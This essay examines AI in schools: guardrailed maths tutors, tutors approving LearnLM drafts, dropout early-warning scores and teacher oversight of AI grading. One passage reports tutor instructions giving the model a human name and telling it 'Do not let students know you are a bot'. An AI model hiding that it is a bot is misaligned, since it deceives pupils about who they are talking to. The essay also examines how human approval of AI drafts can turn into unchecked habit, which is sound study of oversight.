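Written instructions shape much of how an AI tutor behaves. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi, includes the instructions for its tutor. The model must ask one question at a time, address the pupil's particular misconception and not give the answer. The platform also gives the model the correct solution and an explanation of the pupil's likely mistake. If a pupil gets the value of 2r² − 4r wrong when r is −2, the model might ask him what −2 squared is.

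Students can easily get around these limits. When OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025, students could turn it off in the middle of a conversation, and a student with homework due soon has a good reason to do so. A school can remove that option from its own platform, but students can still use an ordinary chatbot on their phones.

The limits matter because practice with an unrestricted chatbot can leave students worse off. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. After a maths lesson, the students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints, or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam without AI.

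| | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

The tutoring version, which withheld answers, prevented most of the harm, but its much better practice scores did not lead to better exam scores. It also had solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from withholding answers. GPT-4 made many more mistakes than current models do. A more accurate chatbot would probably raise practice scores further, but that is no reason to expect better exam results from pupils who copy.

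Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. This is a good argument against letting pupils decide when to turn a study mode off, because they may not notice that doing so harms their learning. A teacher can require pupils to attempt a problem before using the software, and can set a short test without it to find out whether this helped.

### A tutor who picks from suggestions

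Another arrangement puts a person between the model and the pupil. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for online maths tutors. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, each using a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or asking a simpler question. The tutor can edit a reply, request another or choose a different strategy. The pupil never sees the tool. The software replaces names with placeholders and sends only the last ten messages to GPT-4.

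The trial ran for seven weeks in spring 2024 in a school district in the southern United States. The researchers randomly gave some tutors access to the tool, and the analysis covers 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, mostly aged about 8 to 12. When tutors had access, 66% of pupils passed a short test at the end of a lesson, compared with 62% when they did not. Among the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate was 65% with access and 56% without. That would be valuable if it holds up, because pupils can't choose their tutor. But the gain was not significantly larger for these tutors than for the best-rated ones, so it is uncertain whether the tool helps weaker tutors more.

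Tutors with access to the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning somewhat more often and used fewer generic phrases such as "good try". Some complained that its suggestions were "too smart" for the pupils' age and needed simplifying. The trial found no significant effect on end-of-year test scores, but few pupils had many sessions with a tutor who had the tool, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a full year of use.

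Tutors used the tool in only 29% of the sessions where they had it. A tutor who presses the button has already noticed a difficulty and wants ideas, and she then has to pick from several. Both steps make her less likely to accept a suggestion without thinking than if a single draft appeared every time. However, Wang and colleagues couldn't distinguish between types of click, so they couldn't measure how often tutors sent suggestions unchanged.

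### A tutor who approves every message

By contrast, the trial by Google and Eedi had LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching, draft every message. A tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it. This arrangement is close to the fifth level of the automation scale, where the computer acts once a person approves.

The trial took place in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When pupils got a question wrong, some received a written hint. The others chatted with either one of 17 qualified teachers or LearnLM, supervised by one of those teachers. The teachers sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure is 76.4% if changes of one or two characters, usually a deleted emoji, count as approval.

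| Support after a mistake | Corrected the mistake | Got a question on the topic right in the end | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor's approval | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The most interesting result is the 5.5 percentage point advantage over human tutors on the next topic. The plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so there may be no advantage. Pupils attempted the next topic on the same day, so the result is weak evidence of lasting learning.

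The trial had no group that used LearnLM without a tutor. It therefore shows that the supervised system worked about as well as human tutoring, or better, but not how much the supervision contributed.

### Quality or habit

A high approval rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors had stopped checking. The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, for clear reasons, which is some evidence that they were reading them. The most common reason, accounting for 44.3% of the edits, was to adjust the pace, typically by letting pupils move on once they had the answer. LearnLM kept asking why the answer was right, and one tutor said pupils "just got frustrated". Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone.

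These edits also show tutors using their judgement about pupils. A pupil who has found the right answer and wants to leave may understand it or may have guessed. On a second attempt at a question with four options, a guess succeeds one time in three. A tutor who has taught the pupil before can sometimes tell which, but LearnLM's instructions contained nothing about the pupil's earlier sessions.

The evidence on errors is weaker. The trial found only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, the model misquoted a pupil's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9. But the tutors looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that somebody had changed, not in the 2,691 sent as written. Any mistake a tutor missed would be in the second group, so 0.1% is a minimum.

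Speed is another reason for caution. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors with LearnLM handled 3.5 conversations at once instead of 2.3, or about 41 sessions an hour. At around eight messages a session, that leaves 11 seconds for each message, including the time to read what the pupil wrote. That is enough time for a qualified teacher to check a one-line maths question, but it leaves little time to think of a better one.

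Cost also puts pressure on tutors to work faster. In the simulation, a supervised session cost 86p. Less than half a penny of that paid for the AI, and almost all the rest paid for the tutor, so a company that wants cheaper sessions has to give each tutor more conversations or stop asking for their approval.

Eedi could test whether tutors approve drafts mostly out of habit by planting bad ones. If they do, they will approve a similar share of good and bad drafts, particularly when they have four conversations open. Eedi could also have tutors answer some messages before seeing the draft, then ask teachers who weren't in the trial to judge whether the tutor's reply or the draft was better, without knowing which was which.

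Teacher approval also affects what pupils can truthfully be told. The instructions gave the model a human name and included the line "Do not let students know you are a bot". One sample reply to a rude pupil reminded him that he was speaking to a real person. The researchers had told pupils beforehand that tutors might use AI, and a teacher took responsibility for each message. If a company kept those instructions but removed the teacher, that reply would deceive the pupil.

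### Early-warning scores

Schools also use software to predict which pupils will drop out. The predictions can affect pupils who never use the software or know about it. Wisconsin's system estimates how likely pupils in grades six to nine (roughly ages 11 to 15) are to graduate (*Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments*, 2020).

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined nearly ten years of data from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). They found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. The same year, Todd Feathers reported in The Markup, an American news site, that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate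 on time. False alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones.

Both findings can be true. Suppose 8 in 100 pupils overall fail to graduate on time, compared with 25 in 100 of those with a warning. Pupils with a warning are then at about three times the usual risk, yet 75 in 100 of them graduate on time. Some may have done so because a teacher saw the warning and helped, but if that were the main explanation, the overall effect on graduation should have been easier to find.

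Most pupils labelled "high risk" graduate, but a teacher who sees only the label could easily think the pupil will probably fail. She needs to know the label's actual meaning, how old the data are, and which facts raised the score. If a girl's score is high because she missed 20 days of school, the teacher still has to find out whether she was ill, avoiding a bully or looking after her mother. The program can't supply that reason, and each one calls for a different response even though the score is the same.

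*Designing a Feedback-Driven Decision Support System for Dynamic Student Intervention* (Adeyemi and AlOtaibi, 2025) describes a prototype that predicts exam scores, shows how much each factor, such as attendance, contributed to a prediction, and lets teachers enter new results so that the model can update itself. Prediction errors fell by 10.7% after retraining. However, the researchers used a public dataset and simulated the teachers' feedback, so the improvement is not evidence that the system helps real pupils. A factor can also contribute to a prediction without affecting how well a pupil does. If pupils with more tutoring have lower predicted scores, that is probably because struggling pupils get tutors.

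The more modest use is to treat the score as a first check. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) proposes this for universities, with a cheap and imperfect system that indicates which students need a closer look. A named person, such as the head of year, then has to review each flagged student and record her decision. She should also ask teachers about pupils the system did not flag, because a quiet boy with perfect attendance may also be about to leave.

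A warning does little harm if it leads to a friendly conversation, but it can do a lot if teachers expect less of the pupil or move her to an easier course. A school could therefore let the score trigger an offer of help but forbid its use in decisions about grades, sets or discipline.

Perdomo and colleagues raise the more basic objection that information about pupils' schools and districts could direct help just as efficiently as individual scores. If so, a state might do better to pay for counsellors in its struggling schools than to label children. A counsellor with 400 pupils would still have to decide whom to see first, but she could ask their teachers for advice.

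### What a teacher must see to own a grade

A teacher needs different information for grading than for an early warning, because a grade is for work the pupil has already done. For an early warning, she should know as much as possible about the pupil's circumstances. Much of that is a distraction when she grades an essay, because two pupils who hand in the same essay should get the same mark, even if one has failed every previous essay. Software that suggests a mark based on earlier results is predicting the pupil's performance instead of assessing the essay.

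Suppose a program suggests 12 out of 20 for a pupil's essay on the causes of the First World War. Her teacher, Mr Osei, can't take responsibility for that mark if he sees only the total and a fluent paragraph of feedback. He needs the essay, the mark scheme, and a separate mark for each criterion with the passages that support it. If the program gave 2 out of 5 for evidence, he can then check whether it missed a source in the third paragraph. He must also be free to change the mark without asking permission, and able to tell the pupil in his own words why she lost eight marks.

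Automation bias is a risk in grading too, so the teacher should write down his own mark before looking at the program's. If he doesn't have time to do that for 30 essays, he could do it for a random six and any essay close to a grade boundary, but he would still have to read the rest. If his marks and the program's differ by more than a mark or two, he should stop using its suggestions for that assignment until he knows why.

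Not every test needs this much attention. Mr Osei can take responsibility for all the marks on a spelling quiz by writing the answer key and checking any result that a pupil questions. An essay has no such key, and a final grade can decide whether a pupil gets into university, which is partly why EU law will treat grading software as high-risk. If a pupil contests her essay mark, Mr Osei should reread the essay without the program's comments, since they may have misled him the first time.
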